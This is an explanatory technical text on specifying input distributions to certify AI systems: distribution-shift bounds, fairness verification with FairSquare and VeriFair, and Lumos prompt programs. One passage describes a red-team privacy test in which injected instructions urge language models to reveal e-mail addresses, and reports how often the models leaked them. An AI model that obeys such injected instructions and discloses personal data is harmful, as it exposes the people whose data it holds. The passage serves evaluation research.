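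The Act's introductory remarks go further in the provider's favour. Under *Recital 122*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system should be presumed to comply with the relevant data requirement if its training and test data reflect the setting in which it will be used. That condition is the assumption a data specification needs to justify.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside the regulated products in Annex I. The National Law Review counts employment and credit assessment among the Annex III uses, whose original date was 2 August 2026. The 2027 date therefore applies to the lender and Wing's recruiting tool.

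The road classifier is a different case because motor vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). The amended Act applies only a short list of provisions to high-risk systems related to Section B products. That list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, does not include Article 10.

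### Two bounds for nearby distributions

Developers can specify every distribution R that is close enough to a reference distribution Q, such as the distribution of their day pictures, instead of listing conditions. A bound on M's errors under Q then gives a bound under R, in a way that depends on what "close" means.

Suppose first that no event is more than c times as likely under R as under Q, so R(B) ≤ c · Q(B) for every event B. One such event is A, "M gives a wrong answer". Its probability is M's error rate, so

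err_R(M) = R(A) ≤ c · Q(A) = c · err_Q(M).

The other common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and R give to any single event:

TV(Q, R) = sup |R(B) − Q(B)|, over all events B.

If this distance is at most t, the probability of A can't differ by more than t either, and

err_R(M) = R(A) ≤ Q(A) + t = err_Q(M) + t.

Neither derivation uses anything about how M works. Both let the changed part of the data be as bad for M as possible.

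The road classifier has error rates of 2% by day and 40% by night. If D contains only day pictures, a night picture has probability 0 under D and 0.1 in use. No number c multiplied by 0 gives 0.1, so the first bound doesn't exist. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the second bound is 2% + 10% = 12%. The error rate would reach this bound if M got every night picture wrong and those pictures replaced only day pictures that M gets right.

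The first bound becomes available as soon as D contains some night pictures.

| Pictures in D | M's error rate under D | Bound from c | Bound from t | True error rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day only | 2% | None | 12% (t = 0.1) | 5.8% |
| 99% day, 1% night | 2.38% | 23.8% (c = 10) | 11.4% (t = 0.09) | 5.8% |
| 95% day, 5% night | 3.9% | 7.8% (c = 2) | 8.9% (t = 0.05) | 5.8% |

With the developers' held-out bound of 3.2% in place of the true 2%, the 12% becomes 13.2%.

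For rare disasters, the first bound is more useful. If M causes a crash on one in a million pictures drawn from Q, c = 10 limits the crash rate to one in 100,000. With t = 0.1, the limit is just over one in ten, because total variation distance allows all the shifted probability to fall on pictures that cause crashes.

Total variation distance also has no notion of similar pictures. It treats a day picture with one altered pixel as a completely new event. Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn Q into R. This connects distributions with norm balls. Suppose the average move is at most r and never changes a picture's right answer. At most a fraction r/ε of the probability can move further than ε, so

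err_R(M) ≤ Pr_Q[M errs somewhere within ε of the picture] + r/ε.

Suppose a verifier proves that, for 95% of the day pictures, M is right on every picture within distance 5. If an ageing lens then shifts pictures by 0.5 on average, M's error rate is at most 5% + 0.5/5 = 15%. Nightfall is too large a change for this method. If 10% of the pictures are taken at night, and every night picture differs from every day picture by at least 100 in some colour value, the average shift r must be at least 10, so the second term alone is at least 200%.

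### Fairness under reweighting

Fairness measures need a different calculation because they usually compare rates between groups. Demographic parity, a common measure, is the difference between the rates at which a classifier accepts members of two groups. If one group makes up 5% of the applicants, a total variation distance of 0.05 is enough to replace all its members, so its acceptance rate could be anything.

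In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng, Wing and colleagues (2020) developed classifiers that should stay fair when the mix of people changes. They began with a method that already produced a nearly fair classifier on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The gap in acceptance rates between groups was at most 0.02. When they reweighted the same records, the gap rose to at least 0.2, although the distribution of each individual feature barely changed.

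Their class of distributions consists of all such reweightings. Each of the n training records gets a weight wᵢ ≥ 0, and the weights add up to 1. The acceptance rate of a group a becomes

r_a(w) = (Σ wᵢ · h(xᵢ)) / (Σ wᵢ), with both sums over the members of a,

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if the classifier h accepts person i and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers look for classifiers whose gap |r_a(w) − r_b(w)| stays below a chosen limit β for every weighting. Among these, they want the one with the smallest weighted error under the weighting that suits it worst. They treat a second measure, equalised odds, in the same way; it compares the groups' false positive and true positive rates.

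Training works as a game between two procedures:

1. An "adversary" gives more weight to the records that the current classifier gets wrong.
2. A "learner" looks for a classifier with few errors under the new weights that is still fair under all weightings. To do this, it repeatedly finds the weighting with the largest gap, makes the decisions behind that gap more costly, and trains again.
3. After the last round, the algorithm outputs a random choice among the classifiers from all the rounds.

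To find the weighting with the largest gap, the algorithm tries a grid of possible total weights for the groups and solves a linear program for each set of totals. The weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, but fixing each group's total makes the gap a weighted sum, which standard linear programming can maximise.

Mandal and colleagues prove that the procedure comes close to the best fair classifier when the learner's search runs for 36n/β² rounds, where n is the number of training records. With about 1,300 records and β = 0.1, that is about 4.7 million rounds. Their experiments used 5 rounds for demographic parity and 10 for equalised odds, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes more from the measured results than from the theorem.

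They tested it on four data sets:

| Data set | Records used | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 2,020 people | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | High rate of violent crime | Majority white or not |
| Law School | 1,823 students | Passing the bar exam | White or not |
| COMPAS | 2,000 defendants | Reoffending | White and Black |

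The comparison included ordinary logistic regression and three existing fairness methods, which intervene before, during and after training. For each classifier, Mandal and colleagues computed the largest gap that any reweighting of the test data could produce if every weight stayed between (1 − ρ)/n and (1 + ρ)/n and each group kept its total weight. As ρ grew, this gap grew more slowly for their own classifier than for the others on most data sets, under both measures of fairness. However, their classifier's accuracy on the unweighted test data was up to 5–10% lower. On the same data, it was about as fair as the others, except on COMPAS, where the difference reached 12%.

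This test covers a much smaller class than the theorem does. In terms of the two bounds, it allows c = 1 + ρ and t = ρ/2. For demographic parity, a short calculation shows that if a classifier accepts a share r of a group, the permitted reweightings can raise or lower that share by up to ρ · min(r, 1 − r). With ρ = 0.2, two groups with 50% acceptance rates can move to 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points, while two groups at 10% can only move to 12% and 8%. A classifier that gives a definite answer for each person can therefore limit the growth of the gap only by accepting few people or nearly everyone. A randomized classifier can also limit it by giving people similar chances of acceptance, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

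If the weights have no limit, a weighting could place all of one group's weight on a single accepted person and all of the other group's on a single rejected person. To be fair under every weighting, a classifier then has to give any two people from different groups almost the same chance of acceptance, and so treat everyone nearly alike.

Even the full class contains only people already in the records. If the lender's data include nobody over 70, every reweighting gives such applicants zero weight, just as night pictures have probability zero under D. If three of 2,000 records are of people over 70, the test with ρ = 0.2 can raise their share from 0.15% to 0.18%. The full class can raise it to 100%, but that only shows how the classifier treats those three people, who may have little in common with other applicants of their age. Mandal and colleagues suggest extending the work to Wasserstein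 distance, which could allow a 69-year-old's record to be changed into a 72-year-old's, but someone would then have to define the distance between two people.

### Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

All these classes need a number, whether c, t, r or ρ, and if it is too small, the guarantee may be false in use. Developers can use sampling theory as one way to choose it. If they sort pictures into k categories and draw n pictures independently, the expected total variation distance between the observed and true shares is at most ½√(k/n). For 100 categories, this is 0.05 with 10,000 pictures and 0.005 with a million. A neighbourhood of this size allows for an unlucky sample, and it shrinks as the developers collect more day pictures, but the share of driving that happens at night stays at 10%. Choosing t this way therefore brings back the i.i.d. assumption that the neighbourhood was supposed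 to relax.

Developers could instead measure how much their data changed in the past. If the mix of traffic never moved by more than 0.03 from one year to the next, they might set t to 0.03. This allows the data to change but assumes that the next change will be no larger than earlier ones, which is Hume's Uniformity Principle applied to the rate of change. The measurement also depends on the categories used to group the data. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, 2,000 points alternate between source and target. The two distributions look alike when the points are grouped into intervals, yet their total variation distance is 1 because they have no point in common.

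Knowledge of the subject can supply a value for t from outside the training data. In the trip records, 10% of the driving is after dark, and weather records might add 3% for daytime snow. The total variation distance for both changes together is at most the sum of the two, so t = 0.13 would cover them. But this value accounts only for changes that somebody thought to look up.

Anyone who knows that the missing 10% is night driving can also get a tighter bound than a distance gives. Using the 1,000 labelled night pictures, the developers obtained a bound of 7.5% for the actual mixture, compared with 13.2% from t = 0.1. The larger bound covers any change of that size, including one in which a tenth of the pictures are static. It is useful mainly when nobody has labelled examples of what is missing.

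A certificate can also give the largest t for which the requirement still holds, so that readers can decide whether it is large enough for their use. If the road classifier may misclassify at most 5% of pictures and the held-out bound is 3.2%, the requirement holds up to t = 0.018. A taxi firm that does a tenth of its driving in the dark, which the data don't cover, needs a larger t. A firm that drives only in daylight still has to find out whether snow, roadworks and everything else missing from the data will together stay below 1.8% of its driving.

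## Population models written as probabilistic programs

Reweighting can only change how often the people already in the records appear. A population model can also generate people whom nobody has recorded, and anyone who can read its code can see what it assumes and change it. If a lender's records contain nobody over 70, the staff can add a line that makes 3% of the applicants that old, although they then have to decide what incomes to give them. (Similar programs can generate other inputs, such as prompts for a language model.)

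*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool of the same name that takes a population model and a decision program and tries to prove that the program's decisions are fair or unfair.

### A population in four lines

Their illustration is about hiring. With the variables renamed, the population model is:

```
ethnicity  ~ normal(0, 10)
rank       ~ normal(25, 10)
experience ~ normal(10, 5)
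if ethnicity > 10:  rank = rank + 5
```

"~" stands for a random draw, and normal(25, 10) is a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10. Each run produces one applicant, with a college rank (lower is better) and years of work experience. Ethnicity is a number only for convenience, and the 15.9% of the population with a value above 10 count as the minority.

The four lines fully define a distribution because they determine how often a run produces each kind of applicant. The draws are independent, so the variables are connected only by the other lines. Here that is the last line, which puts minority applicants five places further down the college ranking.

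The decision program hires an applicant if rank ≤ 5 or experience − rank > −5. Someone from the 20th-ranked college therefore needs more than 15 years of experience. The program never reads ethnicity. The property to prove is

Pr[hired | minority] / Pr[hired | not minority] > 1 − ε, with ε = 0.1.

This is a version of demographic parity that uses the ratio of the two acceptance rates instead of their difference. It resembles the "80% rule" in US guidance on hiring discrimination, under which the ratio should be at least 0.8.

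### Filling a region with boxes

FairSquare first translates both programs into one logical formula. Each assignment becomes an equation and each "if" becomes a condition. For applicants who are hired and do not belong to the minority, the result simplifies to

ethnicity ≤ 10 and (rank ≤ 5 or experience − rank > −5).

The random draws are missing from this formula, which only describes which values lead to the outcome. Since three draws determine everything that happens in a run, each run corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space, and the formula picks out a region φ of that space. The probability of the outcome is the volume of φ, with each part weighted by how likely the draws are to land there:

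Pr[hired and not minority] = ∫ p(ethnicity) · p(rank) · p(experience), taken over φ.

One face of φ is slanted, because the program compares experience with rank, and integrals over such regions often have no simple formula. Boxes are easy, however. The probability of landing in a box is the product of one probability per variable, and any statistics library can supply those. FairSquare therefore fills φ with boxes that do not overlap. Suppose it starts with these three, all with ethnicity ≤ 10, a condition that 84.1% of applicants meet:

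- rank up to 5, any experience: 84.1% × 2.3% = 1.9%
- rank from 5 to 15, experience above 10: 84.1% × 13.6% × 50% = 5.7%
- rank from 15 to 20, experience above 15: 84.1% × 15.0% × 15.9% = 2.0%

Together they show that the probability is at least 9.6%. To find an upper limit, the tool fills the region where φ is false in the same way. That region includes all minority applicants (15.9%), other applicants with a rank above 15 and at most 10 years of experience (35.4%), and other applicants with a rank above 20 and 10 to 15 years of experience (19.9%). The probability of φ is therefore at most 28.9%. The true value is 15.6%, and adding more boxes brings both limits closer to it.

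FairSquare uses a solver to find each box, which consists of a lower and an upper edge for each variable such that every point between them satisfies the formula. No box may overlap an earlier one. With only these conditions, the solver could keep returning boxes of very improbable applicants, such as those with 90 years of experience. FairSquare therefore approximates each normal curve by a few flat steps and searches for boxes with high probability under this approximation, lowering the threshold when it finds no more. It also extends each box as far as the formula allows. A bad approximation makes the search slower but can't make a bound wrong, because FairSquare computes each box's probability from the real curve.

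The tool does the same for hired minority applicants and combines the results into bounds on the ratio. It doesn't need exact values. Once it has shown that the program hires at most 12% of minority applicants and at least 15% of the others, the ratio is at most 0.8, which proves the program unfair. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probabilities, so the method eventually reaches a verdict unless the ratio is exactly 0.9. This may take a long time, because computing such volumes is known to be hard.

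### One number in the population model

In the hiring example, the decision program hires 9.0% of minority applicants and 18.6% of the others. The ratio is 0.48, so FairSquare proves the program unfair. The whole difference comes from the last line of the population model. If the 5 in that line becomes 0, college rank and experience no longer depend on ethnicity, and the same program is exactly fair.

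| Places added to minority applicants' rank | Minority applicants hired | Others hired | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 17.4% | 18.6% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 14.2% | 18.6% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 9.0% | 18.6% | 0.48 |

The verdict changes when the difference between the groups is about 0.8 places. Anyone relying on the verdict therefore needs to know the real difference quite precisely, and they can't learn it by inspecting the decision program because it is a fact about the applicants.

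FairSquare checks one distribution at a time, because the parameters of the random draws must be constants. In this example, a proof for 0.5 also covers the distributions for every added number between 0 and 0.5, because the ratio falls steadily as that number grows. This shortcut would be unreliable with many uncertain parameters that move the ratio in different directions.

Albarghouthi and colleagues also repair the program by multiplying experience by 5 before subtracting the rank, and FairSquare then proves the repaired program fair. The new ratio is 0.95, but most of the improvement comes from hiring far more applicants. The original program hired about 17% of all applicants, while the repaired one hires 82% of minority applicants and 87% of the others. If the firm raised the hiring threshold until the repaired program also hired about 17%, the ratio would be only 0.71.

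### Thirteen programs and three populations

For their main test, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used the Adult data set, on which Mandal and colleagues also tested reweighting. Four of the programs were decision trees, four were support vector machines (which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold) and three were tiny neural networks. The researchers then added versions of two of these programs that they had altered to favour women, making 13 in total. A program counted as fair if the share of women it predicted to have a high income was more than 0.85 times the share of men.

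The FairSquare evaluation used three population models fitted to the same data. The first draws every variable independently. The second is a Bayesian network, in which some variables depend on others. It draws a person's sex, then a capital gain that depends on sex, and then age, education and capital loss, which depend on both. The third adds a rule that nobody has more years of education than years of life. FairSquare ran for up to 900 seconds on each of the 39 combinations of population model and classifier.

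| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent variables | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| First Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Second Bayesian network | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 11 | 7 |

FairSquare reached a verdict on the same 11 programs under the first two models. All 11 were fair when the variables were independent, but six were unfair under the first Bayesian network. Three of the five decision trees were unfair, even though none of them uses a person's sex as an input. Two competing tools that also compute exact guarantees each solved only three of the 13 problems with the first Bayesian network and none with the second.

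The code printed in *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the same work, shows why the verdicts change. The support vector machine SVM4 depends almost entirely on capital gains and predicts a high income for anyone with a gain above about $3,840. In the Bayesian networks, women's gains have a mean of $568 and a standard deviation of about $4,900, while men's have a mean of $1,329 and a standard deviation of about $8,300. About 25% of women and 38% of men therefore exceed the threshold, a ratio of 0.66. The independent model draws everyone's gains from one distribution, so the ratio is almost exactly 1.

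Anyone with the income data could reject the independent model by comparing the average capital gains of women and men. In that model, about one person in 430 also has a negative age. The Bayesian networks are flawed too, because their normal distributions give 45% of women a negative capital gain, although the data list losses as a separate variable. FairSquare's proofs are correct for these imaginary populations, but a reader cannot tell from a proof that the population is unrealistic.

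Such defects can determine the verifier's verdict. The altered version of SVM4 lowers the threshold for women to about $1,920, which raises the share of women above it from 25% to 39% and the ratio to 1.03. The share rises this much because the normal curve places 14% of women between the old and new thresholds. If hardly any real women had gains in that range, the alteration would leave the ratio near 0.66.

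This experiment also illustrates the circularity argument, since the decision programs and the population models come from the same records. The shared source does no harm here because Albarghouthi and colleagues were testing a verification method. But a company that certified its own hiring program this way would learn little about people outside its data.

### Sampling instead of integrating

The largest neural network in these tests had three inputs and two hidden units, and FairSquare could not determine whether it was fair under any of the three population models. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) replaced FairSquare's boxes with random sampling. Its tool, VeriFair, runs the population model to generate people, passes them to the decision program, and counts the acceptances in each group.

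The hard part is deciding when to stop sampling. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a number of samples fixed in advance. If a verifier checks the result after every new sample and stops as soon as it seems convincing, each check adds a chance of being misled, so the stated confidence is no longer correct. VeriFair uses an adaptive version of the inequality, with slightly wider margins that hold at every sample size simultaneously. It can therefore keep sampling until the margins are narrow enough to determine whether the ratio meets the requirement.

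Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair on the same 39 problems, allowing each verdict at most a 10⁻¹⁰ probability of being wrong. VeriFair reached a verdict on each one in under 200 seconds. All 13 programs were fair under the independent model, and seven were unfair under each Bayesian network. VeriFair's verdicts matched all of those FairSquare had reached.

The new results also help resolve a contradiction that appears in both the preprint and the published version of the FairSquare paper. The text describes DT44, a decision tree with 44 conditions, as unresolved under the first Bayesian network, with a ratio somewhere between 0.70 and 0.88, but the results table lists the same tree as proved unfair. The paper's total of 11 unfair programs is correct only if the table is right, and VeriFair also found DT44 unfair.

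VeriFair can handle much larger programs because it only has to run them. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a network that recognises drawings of dogs, with two other networks generating drawings in the style of people inside and outside the United States. The networks have about 16 million parameters in total. The recogniser identified dogs drawn in the non-US style at about 59% of the rate for the US style, so it failed a required ratio of 0.85. VeriFair needed about five minutes to establish this with an error probability of 10⁻⁵, and about ten minutes with 10⁻¹⁰. The time only roughly doubled because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the permitted probability of error.

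Verification takes much longer when the required ratio is close to the true one. With a requirement of 0.60 and Δ = 10⁻⁵, the same check took 84 hours, and with 0.59 it had not finished after 96 hours. FairSquare would have the same problem. VeriFair is also slow when a property concerns a very rare group, because it generates people from the whole population and discards those outside the group.

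VeriFair gives up certainty and a certificate that others can check. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness as a Program Property* that FairSquare's boxes can serve as a certificate, because an auditor can confirm that each box lies inside the right region and add up the volumes again. VeriFair leaves only a record of random draws, which an auditor would have to trust or repeat. In exchange, the auditor doesn't need to see inside the decision program, which a company may prefer to keep secret.

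The choice of population model matters much more than the choice between VeriFair and FairSquare. VeriFair's one in ten billion chance of error is negligible in practice, but it only covers unlucky samples from the population model. If the real difference in college rank is 5 places and the model sets it to 0, VeriFair will approve the hiring program with the same Δ, and FairSquare will approve it with certainty.

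### A population model from a public agency

Bastani and colleagues suggest obtaining population models by fitting a statistical model to "the data", which could be the developers' own training records. *Fairness as a Program Property* describes a more independent source, a hypothetical government agency that publishes a population model based, for instance, on census data. Any organisation that uses an algorithm for consequential decisions such as hiring would then have to measure the algorithm's fairness against the agency's current model.

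This would remove several of the shared grounds. A lender could no longer choose a population that makes its own program look better or has the same gaps as its records. The agency would also have far more data than most firms. A survey needs several hundred minority applicants to distinguish a difference of 0.8 places in college rank from no difference when individual ranks vary by 10. A small firm may never see that many, but a census office can easily find them. Every firm would face the same published test, so outsiders could compare the results and criticise the model's assumptions, including any that allow negative ages.

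However, a firm's applicants can differ from the residents in a census. Suppose minority residents attended colleges ranked 5 places lower on average, but the firm recruits mainly at a few colleges where both groups study. The difference among its applicants might be close to 0. The agency, relying on its model, would then reject a program that treats the firm's real applicants equally. Conversely, an advertisement that reaches different parts of each group could create a difference that doesn't exist among residents, and the agency would approve an unfair program. Correcting for this requires information about applicants that usually only the firm has.

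The published model may also lack variables that the decision program reads. A census might record age, education and occupation, but it won't record a person's late payments to one bank. The bank would have to add a few lines that generate late payments from the other variables, and would probably fit them to its own records. Those lines could matter as much as "rank + 5" does in the hiring example, so an auditor should examine them first.

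Some fairness properties also require the correct decision for each person. Equal opportunity, for instance, compares acceptance rates only among qualified members of each group. Census data doesn't show who would have repaid a loan or done a job well. If these labels come from the lender's past decisions, any prejudice in those decisions enters the test, no matter who wrote the rest of the population model.

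Publishing the population model creates another problem, because developers can adjust a program until it passes. Albarghouthi and colleagues were already working on automatic repair, which looks for the smallest change that makes an unfair program fair for a given population model. If a firm repaired its program against the agency's model, it would have used that model to build M, and a pass on the same model would then be weak evidence of fairness among real applicants. The agency could publish one model for firms to work with and withhold a second, built from different survey responses, for the official check, much as developers hold out test data. That would catch programs tuned to chance features of the first sample, but not programs that exploit an assumption common to both models, such as normally distributed capital gains.

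## Specifying the prompts a language model will receive

A population model can describe a job applicant with three numbers, but a language model receives prompts, which are texts of any length, sometimes with pictures. Nobody can set a lower and an upper limit for a sentence, as they could for each of those numbers. The small language models in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the number of possible 20-token prompts has 94 digits.

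Norm balls don't work for text either. "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" and "Is this drug unsafe in pregnancy?" differ by two letters but need opposite answers. "I'm expecting, can I have one of these?" shares no words with the first question but needs the same answer.

A simple distribution is easy to write down, but it doesn't produce anything a user would send. One of Wu and Hilton's distributions draws each token independently, according to its frequency in English text. A sample from it contains the words "is invent School not found from". A certificate for such prompts would reveal little about real conversations.

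### From a graph to a prompt

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, write the distribution as a program, as FairSquare's users do for populations. Lumos is their programming language for such specifications. Each program starts from a graph, a set of nodes with lines (edges) between some of them, in which nodes and edges carry pieces of text. One of their examples uses PrimeKG, a medical graph with over 100,000 nodes, whose edges record facts such as which drug treats which disease. The program tests whether M can answer multiple-choice questions about drugs:

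1. Draw a drug from the graph.
2. Draw a disease that the drug treats, and another for which it is dangerous. With the drug, these form a random subgraph, for example metoprolol, hypertension and asthma.
3. Insert the names of the diseases into a template: "Which drug treats {disease 1} and is contraindicated for {disease 2}?"
4. Add background text about the three nodes and four possible answers, one of them correct.
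5. Send the prompt to M. A judge, here a simple comparison of strings, checks whether M chose the right drug.
6. Repeat all this 1,000 times, starting afresh each time, and compute an interval for the probability of a right answer.

The programmer also chooses a weight for every node, and both the weights and the order of the draws affect how likely each question is. If all drugs have equal weight, a drug with one use and one contraindication comes up as often as a drug with 10 uses and 20 contraindications. The first drug yields one question and the second yields 200, so the first drug's question is 200 times as likely as any one of the second's. To make all questions equally likely, the programmer would have to change the weights.

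Other programs produce whole conversations. One uses a graph whose nodes are questions that might elicit harmful answers and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program follows the edges to choose three questions and sends each one to M together with the conversation so far. The run counts as a success only if the judge finds all three answers safe.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

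If the runs are independent and M fails with the same probability p in each, the number of failures in n runs follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every value of p that the observed number of failures, k, doesn't make too implausible. At 95% confidence, its ends satisfy

Pr[at most k failures, if p = p_high] = 2.5% and Pr[at least k failures, if p = p_low] = 2.5%.

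The lower end is 0 if k is 0, and the upper end is 1 if k is n. The calculation uses exact binomial probabilities, so the interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time for any number of runs.

If 300 prompts produce no failure and only an upper bound on the failure rate is needed, the calculation used for the 299 daytime pictures gives 0.99%. The two-sided interval would have an upper limit of 1.22%.

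The bound of 0.99% applies only to prompts from that program. Suppose a medical assistant gives a wrong answer to 1% of questions that spell the drug's name correctly and to 30% of those that misspell it. If 2% of questions contain a misspelling, the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%.

If 20% of prompts contain misspelled names, and the model fails on 30% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. A program that copies names from PrimeKG never misspells them, so testing on its prompts would give a failure rate of 1%. Developers could add misspelled names to the graph and, as with day and night pictures, bound the two failure rates separately, but only if they think of misspellings first.

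### Right turns in the rain

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small models that answer questions about pictures, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The graph contains a car, a road barrier, an empty road and the weather, and a driving simulator turns each sampled subgraph into a picture. The intervals below are for the probability of a correct answer. Chaudhary and colleagues report 200 samples and 95% confidence for each.

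| Question to the model | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the vehicle's route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
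| Does a building block the vehicle's route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

(The sample sizes may not be exactly as stated. For clear weather, the paper gives Qwen2-VL's share of correct right-turn answers as 83.2%, which is impossible with 200 samples, and some of the intervals are too narrow for that number.)

Chaudhary and colleagues emphasise Qwen2-VL's sharp drop in performance on right turns in the rain and call its answers unsafe. However, the correct answer to the question about these turns is always "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. In the failure they print, Qwen2-VL advises against the turn because of poor visibility, which they describe as more cautious than necessary. Llava's mistakes about stopping seem more dangerous. In one case, it answered that the road was clear when there was a barrier straight ahead.

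The stopping test includes scenes with and without a barrier, so a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. A model's score still depends on how often the barrier appears. The English description of the test weights both cases equally, so a model that always said "stop" would score 50%, but it would score 1% if barriers appeared in only 1% of scenes. Neither weight is an estimate of how often cars encounter barriers.

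### E-mail addresses

The privacy test covers two language models, Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion). It uses ten texts from a public collection of the energy company Enron's e-mails. Each text stops just before somebody's e-mail address, which the model should not supply. The program puts a random mixture of instructions before each text, urging the model to disclose the address, for example by claiming that the user has permission.

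For this test, Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the single answer and the judge with Beaver, a tool that calculates limits on the probability that M keeps the address private, taking all its possible responses to a prompt into account. They ran Beaver on 50 random prompts for each text. Its results are probabilities, not counts of failures, so they used an empirical Bernstein bound in place of the Clopper-Pearson interval. It adds a margin to the average of the 50 upper limits and subtracts one from the average of the lower limits. With a 2.5% risk at each end, the margin is

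√(2V · ln 80 / n) + 7 · ln 80 / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance among the n results. Even if all 50 are identical, so that V = 0, the margin is 20.9 percentage points. Getting it down to one point would take more than 1,000 prompts.

The probability of keeping the address private, averaged over the ten texts, lies between 39% and 90% for Llama and between 52% and 76% for Qwen. The 95% confidence applies to each text separately, so the chance that all ten intervals are correct is guaranteed only to be at least 50%.

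Qwen's average combines two very different groups of texts. For three texts, the upper bound is 20.9%, the lowest possible with 50 samples, so Beaver must have found that Qwen was almost certain to fail on every prompt. For the other seven, the upper bound is 100%, and the test did not establish any leak. Qwen's upper bounds were the same without the added instructions, so the certificate does not show that those instructions made Qwen disclose more. Llama's average upper bound was 100% without the instructions and 90% with them.

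When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one response to each prompt, the Clopper-Pearson interval was 94–99% for both models. They explain that this check covers only the models' default way of choosing words, while Beaver covers everything a model might generate. One buyer could therefore read "at least 94%" and another "at most 76%" about the same model and the same prompts.

### Who checks the specification

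The Clopper-Pearson calculation requires independent runs with the same probability of failure. Lumos restarts the program for every run, but the outside tools it calls must also behave the same way each time and keep no data from earlier runs, which an auditor can check. If a company updates the judge halfway through a test, the calculation is no longer valid.

It is harder to check whether the prompts and the judgements are the right ones. Chaudhary and colleagues' paper has no limitations section, but they acknowledge that the results depend on the judge's accuracy and that nobody knows how to build a flawless judge for subjective questions. They also note that no program can guarantee that a tool has drawn a picture or rewritten a prompt correctly. Their examples use judges from earlier work, including a search for typical refusal phrases and a detector based on another language model,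 GPT-4o.

Evaluators can allow for a judge's mistakes if they have measured them. If the judge misses a random 20% of harmful answers, and 300 prompts produce no reported failure, the bound on the true failure rate rises from 0.99% to 0.99% / 0.8 ≈ 1.24%. But if the judge misses every harmful answer in Welsh, no number of samples will reveal them.

Chaudhary and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to write Lumos programs from English descriptions. They refined the descriptions up to three times, compared the programs with their own, and report that Claude got all six right. But the printed program for the medical questions has a serious mistake. It selects nodes whose first piece of text is "drug" and later prints the first piece of text of each possible answer, so all four of M's options would be "drug". Any model would be right about a quarter of the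 time, and 1,000 samples would give a narrow, valid interval around 25% that doesn't measure how well M answers medical questions.

Another of the programs adapts its questions to M's answers. If M complies with a question, the next one must be closer to a harmful goal. If M complies with the closest question, the program has no valid next question and stops with an error. Discarding these runs would remove conversations in which M had just complied with the most harmful request. The English description already had this gap. Claude's Python version of the same test instead ends the conversation early and keeps the result.

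Claude did not have to supply the assumptions in these tests, because the descriptions already specified the nodes and edges or the file that contained them, the sampling rules and the judge's task. If developers let a language model invent all of that too, and M is the same model or learned from similar text, the graph may leave out the questions that M handles badly because it has rarely seen them. The specification and M would then share the same grounds, as in the circularity argument. Nurses who answer patients' questions every day would be a more independent source for the graph, and the hospital's records could supply the weights.

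### Failures too rare to sample

Developers could try to avoid choosing realistic weights by using a very broad distribution, D, that gives every plausible prompt some probability. If no prompt is more than a million times as likely in use as under D, a failure rate of one in a billion under D limits the rate in use to one in a thousand. But confirming a rate of one in a billion by sampling would take about three billion prompts without a failure.

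Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. Using models with one, two and four layers, they estimated how often a model would choose a particular token next. They obtained the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

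Their most accurate methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose M fails only if two particular words appear, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the failure rate is one in a million. If the test raises both probabilities to 1 in 10, one prompt in 100 fails. Each of those prompts is 10,000 times as common in the test as under D, so it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, and the estimate is again one in a million. The correction requires the exact probability of each prompt under D.

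Other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One splits each prompt's activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

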